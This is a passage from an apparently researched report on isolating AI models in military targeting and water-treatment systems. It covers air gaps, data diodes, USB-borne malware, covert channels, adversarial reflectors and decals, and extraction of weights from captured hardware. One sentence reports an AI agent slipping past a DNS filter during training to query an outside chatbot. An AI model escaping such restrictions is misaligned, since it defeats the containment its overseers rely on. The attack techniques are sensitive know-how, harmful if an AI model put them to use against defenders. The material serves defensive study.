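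An air gap also blocks telemetry, the information that software sends back to its maker about crashes, settings and use. This matters to an intelligence analyst because telemetry could reveal the topics of their questions, which may themselves be secret. But the security company ESET (2021) pointed out that firms like itself find new malware through reports from the computers they protect. Isolated computers send no reports, so malware on them can go unnoticed for longer.

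Finally, an air gap stops the model from calling outside services. Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, query databases or run programs on other machines. On an isolated network, even a hijacked agent can reach only local files and programs. The same restriction can break legitimate software, such as a program that checks its licence online or fetches maps from an outside server, so engineers need to test the whole system offline before they install it.

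### Filtering is different from disconnection

A filtered machine is still physically connected to the internet, and software decides which traffic may pass. One common type is a filter on DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. The filter refuses to look up names that aren't on an approved list, which blocks ordinary browsing but leaves the machine connected. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a DNS filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

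Whoever writes a filter's rules has to anticipate every route, and a mistake can open one without any visible sign. Filters are popular because they are cheap, easy to adjust and compatible with automatic updates. They are a reasonable choice for many systems, and become dangerous only when the owner believes the machine is air-gapped. A machine is filtered if an administrator could put it on the internet by changing a setting. A laptop with its Wi-Fi switched off in a menu is therefore filtered, but one with its radio removed is not.

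### Carrying files on removable media

Someone still has to bring an isolated model new weights, maps, reference documents and lists of known malware, and someone usually wants to take out results and fault logs. The simplest way to carry these files is on a USB drive or a disc.

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) lists controls for this, in two pages meant for the staff of industrial plants. Applied to a new version of the water-plant detector, they would look roughly like this:

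1. The supplier sends the weights file and, separately, its hash.
2. An authorised employee copies the file to a drive that the plant owns, has labelled for this purpose and has reformatted since its last use elsewhere.
3. A separate computer with up-to-date malware lists scans the drive.
4. The employee write-protects the drive, so that the isolated machine can read it but can't add anything to it.
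5. A technician plugs it into one of the few ports that the plant hasn't disabled. The machine logs the drive's serial number, the user and the time.
6. The machine compares the file's hash with the supplier's, and runs only programs on an approved list.
7. Staff scan the drive again afterwards.

These steps protect against different things. The scan finds known malware, but it can't judge the weights, because it has no reference for what the 25 million numbers should be. The supplier's hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. Write protection stops the drive from carrying secrets back, provided that the drive itself, not the computer, enforces it, but it doesn't keep a bad file out.

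The whole procedure depends on people following it every time, including at three in the morning with a pump out of order.

### Data diodes

A data diode replaces some of that carrying with a one-way link. In the usual design, an optical fibre joins two network cards. The sending card has a light source but no detector. The receiving card has a detector but no light source, so software on that side can't send anything back, whatever its privileges.

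Ordinary network software doesn't work over such a link because it needs replies from the receiver. The receiver normally acknowledges each batch of data, and the sender repeats whatever went missing. Diodes therefore come with a helper computer on each side. The first accepts the file, sends the acknowledgements itself and pushes the data through the fibre. The second collects the data and rebuilds the file. The original sender gets a message that the transfer succeeded, but this only means that the first helper has the file.

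Since nobody can ask for a repeat, the sender has to transmit spare data in advance. Suppose the radar classifier's weights travel as 25,000 packets of 1,000 bytes, and the link loses one packet in 100,000 at random. The chance that every packet arrives is

0.99999^25,000 ≈ 0.78,

so more than one transfer in five would fail. If the sender transmits each packet twice and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is one in 10 billion, and the whole file fails about once in 400,000 transfers. In practice losses come in bursts, for instance when the receiving computer is briefly too busy, so designers space the copies out or use more economical error-correcting codes.

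Some problems remain even with plenty of redundant data. If the receiver is switched off all night, the sender can't detect this and keeps transmitting. A monitoring office that stops getting readings can't query the plant to find out whether the pumps have stopped or the link has broken. The usual remedy is a regular "still running" message whose absence triggers an alarm, but somebody then has to telephone to find out the cause. An engineer at the monitoring office who sees a fault can't correct it over the diode either.

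The direction of the diode determines what it protects. An outward diode lets data leave the isolated side but not enter, which suits the water plant, where the main danger is a command from outside. It protects integrity and availability, but malware that got in some other way could still send data out. An inward diode lets data enter but not leave, which suits an intelligence agency that wants to import public reports and satellite pictures without exposing its own files. It protects confidentiality but does not stop a malicious file from coming in with the others.

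An organisation that needs two-way traffic may install one diode in each direction. An attacker could then send commands through one and receive answers through the other, so security depends on the software that inspects the traffic.

### Cross-domain solutions

A cross-domain solution does that inspection. A typical one accepts only a few file types, takes each file apart, checks that every field contains what it should, and builds a new copy without macros or other active content. It also records what passed.

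The system checks files moving up to a more secret network mainly for malware, and files moving down mainly for secrets. To catch secrets, it reads classification labels, searches for forbidden terms and often holds the file until a person has approved it.

A cross-domain solution can check a report more thoroughly than it can check a model. It can confirm that a weights file contains 25 million one-byte numbers and no program code, and that the supplier's signature is valid, but it can't detect whether those numbers make the classifier label a specially painted tank as a bus.

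Outgoing images are also difficult to check because they can hide data. Changing only the lowest bit of every pixel in a 1,000 by 1,000 radar picture can hide 125,000 bytes, and no human reviewer would see the difference. The system can destroy most messages hidden this way by adding slight noise or resizing the picture, but the picture then loses some detail that the recipient may have wanted.

Cross-domain solutions are also complicated programs connected to both networks, so a flaw in their software could give an attacker a way across. Builders often include a diode so that at least the direction of flow doesn't depend on software.

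### agent.btz: in by thumb drive, and probably not out

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program on the military's classified network trying to signal to someone outside. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reconstructed the case from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew about it. The program, agent.btz, had infected both SIPRNet, the secret network, and JWICS, the top-secret one. It copied itself onto every thumb drive plugged into an infected computer, and from the drive to the next computer.

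Nobody established exactly how the malware got in. Former officials thought someone in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. But William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that it entered through a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and he blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The NSA and the military retrieved thousands of drives without finding the first infected one.

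Agent.btz got into the classified networks, but stealing documents from them was harder, because it needed instructions from outside about which files to take and how to send them. Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence it ever reached its controllers or delivered any secret documents. Officers who worked on the clean-up were less definite in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), and one said it was unclear whether information had got out. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reported that Lynn called the incident "a significant compromise" of the classified networks. Even so, Shachtman argued that the program had little chance of sending secrets anywhere, because SIPRNet and JWICS had only minimal connections to the internet. If he is right, the isolation largely prevented documents from leaving, even though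 malware got in.

The air gap did nothing to slow the spread of agent.btz inside the network. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, although agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security firm Symantec had rated in its lowest risk class. The head of US Strategic Command said he had asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month. The NSA found a way to silence the program by answering its signals with an order to shut down, but technicians still had to take infected machines offline and clean them one by one.

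The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010, then allowed limited use. Officers in the field had objected to the ban because many used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. A radar classifier on an isolated laptop would raise the same problem, since images would have to be moved onto it.

### Stuxnet: no instructions needed

Stuxnet was built for sabotage, so it did not need to bring anything out. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Langner (2013) analysed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks on the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. The earlier attack took over industrial controllers, each managing the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges, to raise the gas pressure until rotors broke.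 The later, simpler attack changed the rotors' speed.

In the pressure attack, the plant's own control program ran only when the malicious code allowed it to, and had no direct contact with the sensors and valves. An anomaly detector could not have relied on readings from such a controller.

People still disagree about how Stuxnet got into the plant. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes Langner's view that the attackers avoided the plant's defences by infecting contractors, who sooner or later carried their mobile devices and USB sticks inside. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, who installed a water pump with the malware on it. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* includes Langner's reply that "a water pump cannot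 carry a copy of Stuxnet", and mentions earlier reports of a recruited Iranian engineer and a USB drive. In all these accounts, someone with permission to enter the site brought the malware in, knowingly or not.

The Stuxnet campaign lasted for years. Someone submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it, and Stuxnet became public only in 2010. The damage is less certain. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* gives an estimate of a thousand destroyed centrifuges. Langner cautioned that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's troubles in 2009 could in theory have had another cause, since its centrifuges often broke down.

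Langner also thought that people who recommended air gaps in response to Stuxnet had misunderstood the attack. He has a point, because an air gap can't stop a program that trusted visitors carry in and that already contains everything it needs. But an air gap makes such an attack harder to prepare. The attackers couldn't explore the plant's controllers over the internet and adjust their program day by day, so they had to know the equipment in detail beforehand. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, reportedly told one of de Volkskrant's sources that development cost one to two billion dollars. Two well-known malware researchers doubted that figure. Langner argued that similar attacks on other countries' infrastructure would not require the resources of a state.

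### USB drives as a postal service

Agent.btz and Stuxnet are two of many known examples of malware that can cross an air gap. ESET compared every publicly known set of malware tools built for this purpose, which it calls a framework, and counted 17, four of which became public in the first half of 2020. All 17 ran on Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that automatically runs a program when someone inserts a drive. All could spy, and at least one could also sabotage. Several were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

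ESET divided the frameworks into two types. In the more common "connected" type, the attackers first infect an ordinary internet computer in the same organisation, then wait for someone to carry a drive between it and the isolated machine. The rarer "offline" type doesn't use the internet and seems to need a helper on site to prepare and collect the drive.

About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their components on the isolated side followed a list of tasks, such as copying certain kinds of document, that the attackers could not change later. Replacing USB drives with a diode that only lets data in would make these frameworks useless for spying, because the stolen files could never leave.

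The count has two weaknesses. Three of the 17 frameworks are known only from leaked documents, so ESET had no samples of them to examine. The list is also limited to frameworks that someone discovered, and a tool that didn't use USB drives might have gone unnoticed.

The clearest description of a two-way relay comes from a later case. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how a spying group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus. The drive made several trips:

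1. An employee used a USB drive in an infected internet computer, where the malware copied itself onto it.
2. The employee plugged the drive into the isolated computer and clicked on what looked like a folder but was a program. It installed itself, collected information about the machine and saved this on the drive.
3. Back at the internet computer, the malware sent that information to the attackers' server and received further programs in return.
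4. On the next visit to the isolated computer, those programs ran without anyone clicking on anything.

Stolen files left by the same route. SecurityWeek reported that another tool on the internet-connected computer took files from the drive and sent them to the attackers, and that ESET believed a further component had copied the files from the isolated machine. The amount the group obtained is not public. ESET detected the group's tools at the embassy in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. From May 2022 to March 2024, the same group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a newer set of tools.

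Several of NIST's controls would have broken this chain. A list of approved programs would have stopped the false folder from running. Write protection would have kept the drive from collecting the report in step 2. Reformatting the drive between the two computers would have removed the malware before it reached the second one.

ESET writes that crossing an air gap takes far more resources than breaking into a connected system, and that only well-resourced, persistent groups have built tools for it. Stuxnet was built for sabotage, so ESET's claim that the purpose is always espionage is too broad, and a water plant operator can't rely on it.

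The method is still in use. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. One of the attackers' servers was still running during the investigation. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes two tools that work together. One hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so that a person who opens a familiar document infects the next computer. The other uses a hidden folder on the drive to carry commands in and results out. Park attributes the campaign to APT37 with high confidence but names no air-gapped victim and no stolen data. The analysis shows what the tools can do, but not how long they had been in use.

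### Sound, light and radio

Researchers have also shown that a computer can leak data without a drive or cable. Every computer gives off sound, light, heat and weak radio waves, and a program can control some of these. If it makes the fan run faster for a 1 and slower for a 0, a phone in the same room can record the message. Such routes are called covert channels, and ESET names Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel as one of the most prolific researchers on them.

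Most of the channels are slow and short-range. In experiments that Guri and his colleagues published between 2014 and 2017, fan noise carried up to 900 bits an hour over as much as eight metres. Radio waves from a screen cable carried 13 to 60 bytes a second to a phone one to seven metres away. The activity light of a hard disk sent up to 4,000 bits a second to a fast light sensor with a clear view of it. The team also filmed such a light from a drone outside a window.

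At those rates, the radar classifier's 200 million bits would take about 14 hours to leak by disk light, nearly five days by screen cable at its fastest, and 25 years by fan. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would take a year even by disk light. Covert channels are therefore better suited to stealing a key than a model. A 256-bit encryption key takes 17 minutes by fan. If the owner encrypts the stored weights and an enemy already has the encrypted file, the key is enough to decrypt the model.

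All these covert channels need malware on the isolated computer, because an uninfected machine gives off sound and light but doesn't encode a chosen file in them. The attacker therefore has to cross the gap some other way first. A partial exception is that a spy with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct what is on a screen from its stray radio waves alone, though the spy gets only what the target equipment happens to emit. Some governments shield rooms against this.

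ESET found no publicly analysed attack that had used a covert channel of this kind, and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first, which is sensible for nearly everyone. Data can also travel much farther if the attacker can plant hardware. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*, which summarises a New York Times report of January 2014, describes NSA radio transmitters inside ordinary-looking USB plugs that could send stolen data to a relay station up to eight miles away. Other versions were small circuit boards installed in the computer at the factory or later on site. Such a plug is a hidden network connection, so a computer with one is no longer air-gapped.

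### Insiders and maintenance staff

An employee with access to the isolated machine can copy a model directly to a USB drive instead of leaking it through a fan or disk light. At 100 megabytes a second, copying the radar classifier takes a quarter of a second, and copying the 8-billion-weight language model takes under three minutes.

Nakashima notes that the defences the US military introduced after agent.btz did not prevent a massive transfer of files from a classified network to WikiLeaks, for which the government charged an army intelligence analyst. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out that the analyst, now known as Chelsea Manning, was suspected of copying entire databases onto removable media, a practice the Pentagon had supposedly banned. A court-martial convicted Manning in 2013.

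Locks and disabled ports help against insiders, but some staff must be able to move files or the system is useless. Organisations can require two people for every export, set off an alert when someone copies an unusual amount, and keep the logs on a machine that the model's administrator can't edit. Encrypting the weights makes a copied file unusable without the key, but it doesn't protect the images, answers and documents that authorised users can open.

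Maintenance technicians are a harder case because they usually bring a laptop and spare parts to repair a controller or replace a failed disc, and they need deeper access than any ordinary user. They also visit other sites, and the contractor's security is rarely as good as the plant's. NIST advises treating storage devices from other sources as untrusted. By the same principle, a plant should probably lend technicians a laptop that never leaves the site, pass their files through the scanning station and have an employee watch the work.

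Vetting helps only against people who knowingly do harm. According to Erasmus School of Law, de Volkskrant's article suggests that the Dutch engineer may not have known he was planting a virus at Natanz, and it isn't certain that the Dutch intelligence service took an active part. A background check might have found his link to an intelligence service, if he had one, but it would not have flagged a loyal contractor whose laptop someone else had infected.

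## What do these measures protect in systems that identify targets?

In a targeting system, an air gap and fixed hardware protect the calculation that turns an image into a label. For example, they keep a radar classifier's program and weights as the engineers tested them. They can't protect the image, because the enemy controls much of what is in front of the sensor.

### From a radar image to a label

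The drone in the example carries a synthetic aperture radar, which sends microwave pulses as the drone flies and combines the echoes into one picture. The radar works at night and through cloud or smoke. Surfaces that face it appear bright, so the same tank looks different from the front and from the side.

A detector first searches the picture for objects that stand out from the background and cuts each one out. The classifier then calculates a raw score z for every class on its list and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

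p(class i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus give confidences of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the threshold is 80%, the system reports a tank.

That 84% is not the chance that the object is a tank. The formula divides all the confidence among the listed classes, so a combine harvester would also get three numbers that add up to 1. The chance also depends on how rare tanks are. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank and the classifier mistakes 1% of the others for tanks, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real tank.

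In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) trained five classifiers on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of mostly military vehicles. Each classified between 98.8% and 99.7% of the test images correctly, but those images came from the same collection as the training images, so the scores don't show how well the classifiers would work on images from elsewhere. They note that such networks are sensitive to the viewing angle and to speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. Good training data are also scarce, because radar flights are expensive and armed forces keep many of their images secret.

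Unlike a classifier, identification friend or foe (IFF) needs help from the object it identifies. A radar station or aircraft sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft uses a secret key to calculate the reply. Each question is new, so an enemy can't pass as friendly by replaying a recorded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves much less, since the aircraft may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder.

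IFF establishes which side an object is on, while a classifier establishes its type. Russia and Ukraine both use the 2S1, a Soviet-designed self-propelled howitzer that is one of the MSTAR classes, so correctly classifying a howitzer as a 2S1 would not establish whose it was.

Some systems apply machine learning to radio signals instead of images. Lillis and colleagues describe how small manufacturing differences between transmitters leave traces in their signals, which a model can learn to recognise. Such a model could expose an impostor who has stolen the right codes.

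### What isolation and fixed weights secure

Before a classifier enters service, engineers measure how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank or misses a tank. Those error rates apply only to the weights the engineers tested. If the hardware prevents changes, the model that runs on a drone is the one that passed the tests, and a commander can rely on the measured rates to the extent that conditions resemble those on the test range.

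An intruder could make the system identify friendly vehicles as hostile without changing any of the classifier's 25 million weights. The classifier outputs a class number, which a short table translates into a name such as "tank" or "lorry". Another table may list which types belong to which side. Swapping two rows would relabel every vehicle of those types, while the weights would still match their hash. The tables therefore need the same protection as the weights, either in the signed manifest or in read-only memory. With that protection, the air gap denies a remote intruder a network route to the labels, and the hardware prevents lasting changes to them.

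Fixed weights also make mistakes easier to investigate. If the drone recorded its radar image, investigators can run the same model on it to find out whether the model, the crew or something else was at fault. If the model changed every few weeks, they would first have to establish which version was running.

Isolation also helps keep the model secret. According to Lillis and colleagues, an adversary who collects enough pairs of inputs and outputs can train a copy of a model without ever seeing its weights. An enemy can't submit thousands of images to an isolated system and read the answers, but it can still learn a little by watching which of its vehicles come under attack.

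These measures do not make the model more accurate. If it mistook a certain ambulance for an armoured carrier during testing, it will make the same mistake in operation because the model is fixed in hardware.

### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns

The sensor has to observe the outside world, so the enemy can influence the model's output without a network connection. The enemy can set up decoys, such as inflatable tanks, or use camouflage to make real targets harder to distinguish from their surroundings. Both methods are much older than machine learning and also work against people.

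An attacker with a copy of the model can exploit it with an adversarial pattern. The attacker keeps the weights w fixed and searches for a change d to the image x that makes f(x + d, w) wrong and is small enough to make in the real world. Fixing the weights in hardware does not prevent this, because the attack never alters them.

Lemeire and colleagues simulated such an attack on radar images, with funding from the US Air Force's research office. They used corner reflectors, which are sets of three metal plates at right angles that send radar waves back towards their source and appear as bright spots in the image. They used a computer search to choose positions and orientations for reflectors 30 centimetres across, on and around each vehicle. The attacker had access to the classifier but in most tests did not know the radar's viewing direction. The fooling rate is the share of images that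 the classifier got right without the reflectors and wrong with them.

| Reflectors and the attacker's knowledge | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four, in random positions | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised, direction unknown | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised, direction unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised, direction unknown | 82.2% |
| One, optimised, direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, optimised, direction known exactly | up to 99.2% |

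Bright spots at random positions hardly disturbed the classifier, so most of the effect came from weaknesses specific to the model. The 99.2% is weaker evidence than a result on a new image would be, because the test used the same image that the search had used to optimise the reflector.

The attack has only been simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated one against a synthetic aperture radar system. Their simulation left out echoes between the vehicle and the reflectors. It also left out radar shadows, so the reflectors may seem visible from more directions than they would be. The attacker also needs good estimates of the radar's specifications and has to place each reflector precisely. If the vehicle drives off, any reflectors on the ground stay behind. The fooling rate also counts every wrong label as a success. A tank that the classifier mistakes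 for a howitzer is still a target, so the share of vehicles that would escape attack is probably well below 69%.

Experiments with ordinary cameras have gone further, because a printed sheet is easy to make. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a car detector whose weights the attacker knew. They first inserted patterns digitally into aerial photographs. An optimised pattern on the car's roof lowered the detector's score, on a standard measure that combines missed cars and false alarms, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20%, so about 36 of the 50 points came from covering the roof rather than from optimising the pattern, although Woo and Lee attribute such falls mainly to the optimised patterns. Optimisation mattered more for patterns on the ground beside the car.

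They also give results for real cars with printed sheets, filmed from about 40 metres up in a side street and by a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The table lists the source as Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, so the measurements are probably five years old. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. These percentages don't measure how often the sheets hid a car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the system reports anything above 0.5, a fall to 20% hides the car, but a fall to 75% leaves it at 0.68, and the system still reports it. Sheets on the roof generally worked better than sheets around the car, the reverse of the main digital result. A roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view, while a sheet on the ground has to be in exactly the right place.

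In September 2026, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera published a more cautious study, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed roof decals using only colours that their printer could reproduce. In simulated images from almost directly overhead, a decal used against one program that marks vehicle pixels succeeded in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. At their working resolution of 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is 36 pixels wide, so most of its fine detail disappears. Against detectors that draw a box around each vehicle, the decals did at most 2.6 percentage points better than a plain object of the same size.

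The same study shows why published pictures of such attacks can mislead. In a test on 24 images, decals designed for each image succeeded every time, while a single printable decal for all vehicles succeeded on 10. A driver can't print a new decal for every photograph a drone might take, so only the second result is relevant in the field.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. If p is the true success rate, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 13.3%. The test is evidence against a high success rate, but it can't rule out the 12.1% that the simulation predicted. The decal succeeded once in a closer photograph, outside the simulated range.

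On this evidence, a printed sheet does not reliably hide a vehicle from a drone at any distance. The drone's height is only one factor, since a stronger lens puts more pixels on the vehicle. Reflectors could be a more serious threat, because a bright spot doesn't blur away as a fine pattern does, but their effect still has to be demonstrated outside a computer. None of these experiments involved a military system in service.

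### Why one weakness works on every copy

Two drones with the same program and weights will give the same answer to the same image, so an enemy who finds a pattern that deceives one drone can use it to deceive the whole fleet under the same conditions.

Extra drones are less useful as a check when they all use the same classifier. Suppose a pattern causes a classifier to misidentify a target 10% of the time. Three drones with independent classifiers would all be wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three drones with identical classifiers, viewing the target from the same direction, would all be wrong in 10% of cases. Sending the drones to different sides of the target restores some independence because each captures a different image.

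Fixed weights also keep the weakness in place until someone replaces the part, so the enemy has time to test the pattern and can save it for an important operation.

A fleet could carry several different models, so that no single pattern fools all of them. The evidence that this works is mixed. Reflector positions that Lemeire and colleagues optimised for one classifier fooled a different one 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled the first, although patterns optimised for other classifiers transferred less well. All their models had trained on the same public images, which probably made transfer easier than it would be to a model trained on secret images. In one of the tests by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal designed for one model beat a plain decal by 15 percentage points on that model and by 3 on another. Using several models is also expensive, because engineers have to test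 each one separately and, if the weights are built into the wiring, each needs its own chip.

### Several sensors, rejection and human confirmation

A second kind of sensor makes deception harder because each responds to different physical properties. A printed decal does little to a radar echo, and a metal reflector looks odd in a photograph. Requiring both sensors to agree usually means missing more targets. If radar and camera each find 90% of tanks independently, both will find only 81%. Cloud can also leave the drone with radar alone. An enemy can also build a decoy for several sensors at once, for example by adding a heater and metal plates to an inflatable tank.

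Rejection means that the system reports "unknown" when its confidence is too low. It helps against attacks that lower confidence in the right answer without producing a strong wrong one. Shrestha and colleagues illustrate successful attacks on a detector in which scores of 0.57 to 0.90 fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, just low enough for the system to drop the vehicle. A system that sent every detection scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 to an analyst would have caught these cases, but the analyst would have had more images to check. Rejection doesn't help if the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence, or if nobody looks at the objects marked "unknown".

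An operator can tighten the threshold without a new chip, which makes it a useful emergency repair for a fixed model.

Woo and Lee suggest comparing successive video frames, because a pattern that hides a car in one frame may produce erratic results in the next. They also suggest combining several detectors, but they tested neither idea.

Human confirmation works best against false alarms. A person who sees a photograph of a bus with a strange pattern on its roof will probably recognise a bus, and can also check IFF replies, maps and reports from troops nearby. It works badly against hidden targets, because nobody is asked to confirm a vehicle that the model missed. It is also weaker for radar than for photographs. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find radar images hard to interpret, so users depend on the algorithm and an attacker doesn't have to be subtle. An analyst who can't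 read the image and has ten seconds to decide will mostly rely on the model's confidence score.

### When the enemy has the device

Capturing a device gives an enemy the access to its model that the air gap had denied them. Lillis and colleagues cite a report that Iran captured a US drone by jamming its sensors and feeding it false satellite positions. They warn that an enemy could extract the weights from a captured device and use them to prepare attacks from a distance. Every other drone carrying the same model would then be at risk.

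Reading a model's weights can be easy. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) tested a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other machines that process data on board. Naskar loaded two image classifiers and a small language model, then recovered all their weights byte for byte from the working memory that the main processor and AI processor share. This required administrator rights on a running board, but no security flaw. The test therefore shows what could be done by a malicious administrator or an enemy who has already broken into the operating system, but not that someone could recover the weights from a locked, switched-off computer in the wreckage of a drone.

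Naskar proposes keeping the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypting them inside the processor, a small piece at a time, just before use. On paper, the design would keep 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed, but nobody has built the chip. The encryption keeps the weights secret but doesn't protect them from tampering. It combines each weight w with a secret number k by flipping the bits of w wherever k has a 1, written c = w ⊕ k. If an attacker flips one bit of c, decryption flips the same bit of w, and the change goes undetected. Naskar calls this the most urgent gap to close. The design also assumes that the attacker won't open the chip, disturb it to cause errors, or measure its power use and radio emissions, though a state laboratory with a captured drone would probably try all three.

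Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, pointed out that memristor chips and others that calculate inside their memory have to store their weights unencrypted, because encrypted weights would have to leave the memory for decryption, which defeats the purpose of the design. An attacker with fine probes could therefore read the weights from the circuits around the memory cells.

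Their first countermeasure uses small manufacturing differences between chips. In simulations with a model that classifies small photographs, they adjusted the weights to suit one particular chip. With those weights, the model was about 91% accurate on that chip but only 40% to 70% accurate on others. This would hinder anyone trying to sell cloned chips. It would be less of an obstacle to an army looking for the model's weaknesses, because the army would still have the stolen weights and could adjust them by further training, much as the legitimate maker does.

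The other countermeasure rearranges the weights of a layer, so that the model works only with a key that puts the layer's inputs in the matching order. The chip keeps the key in memory that is erased when the power goes off. With a random key, accuracy was below 20%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Huang and colleagues considered only an attacker who guesses the key, not one who works out the order from the stolen weights. They suggest downloading the key from the cloud at each start, but an air-gapped drone can't do that, so ground crew would have to load the key before take-off.

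### Weights that nobody can erase

Armed forces normally plan to erase the secret data in a device before the enemy can examine it. For an IFF transponder, this means erasing a short key, and changing the key regularly limits the damage if the erasure fails. Weights formed in a chip's wiring cannot be erased or changed, so designers have to encrypt them, provide a way to destroy the chip, or accept that the enemy may learn them.

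Encrypting the weights and erasing only the key works when the weights are in ordinary read-only memory. Erasing a 256-bit key takes far less time and power than overwriting 25 megabytes of weights. But if the processor puts the decrypted weights in ordinary working memory, an intruder can alter them there. Decrypting them inside the processor, as in Naskar's design, would keep them from most attackers, though the design also needs an integrity check.

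Encryption doesn't work in the same way when the wiring does the multiplication, because the circuit needs the true weights in place. A designer could borrow the idea from Huang and colleagues and make the connections between fixed layers depend on an erasable key. A laboratory that opened the chip could still read the weights from the metal, but not how the layers connect. It is unclear whether this would stop a determined analyst.

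Any erasable key also needs a trigger. If the key's memory depends on a battery, a crash that cuts the power erases the key, but so does a flat battery in a healthy drone. If the battery survives the crash, something else has to trigger the erasure, such as a switch in the casing, a timer or the loss of radio contact. If loss of contact is the trigger, an enemy could disable drones in flight by jamming the radio. Lillis and colleagues describe an encryption chip that clears its data when a built-in sensor detects an unusual current, a sign of laser tampering, and suggest that chips storing weights in memory cells could use something similar. Making a trigger more sensitive reduces the risk of missing a capture but makes it more likely to disable healthy drones.

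Physical destruction doesn't depend on how the chip stores its weights. A charge or a heating element could destroy the circuits, but it has to work after a crash, leave no readable fragments, and not go off while a technician is repairing the drone. A missile that explodes on its target nearly solves the problem without extra equipment, but a reconnaissance drone may land intact in a field.

Accepting disclosure means assuming from the start that the enemy will obtain the weights. Engineers would then test the classifier against attackers who have a full copy, and keep flight plans, radio keys and lists of current targets in erasable memory. They would also have to decide in advance what to do after a loss. Giving each drone its own encryption key prevents one stolen key from unlocking the other drones, but because all the drones carry the same weights, extracting them from one drone exposes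 the model in all of them.

Permanent weights therefore suit an air-defence radar on a guarded base better than a drone over enemy territory. The drone could instead keep its weights in an encrypted file in rewritable storage, with secure boot to reject altered versions and a key that is erased if the drone is captured. The weights would be less permanent, but the crew could erase them.

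## What do these measures protect in infrastructure control?

Water plant operators can worry less than an army about erasing a model's weights, because their hardware is less likely to be captured. Their difficulty is that the anomaly detector depends on probes and controllers that other people can reach, and the pumps it monitors have to keep running. An air gap and fixed hardware protect the detector's calculation, as they do a radar classifier's. How much that protects the town's drinking water depends on where the model sits in the plant and what it can do there.

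### Where the models sit

Engineers often describe a plant's network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six allied countries, maps the main uses of AI onto this model. The table adds examples from the water plant.

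| Level | Equipment | In the water plant | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Chlorine probe, flow meter, dosing pump | Supplies the data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that sets the dosing pump's speed | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Screens on which operators watch the treatment | Early warning of equipment faults |
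| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Planning, billing, email | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

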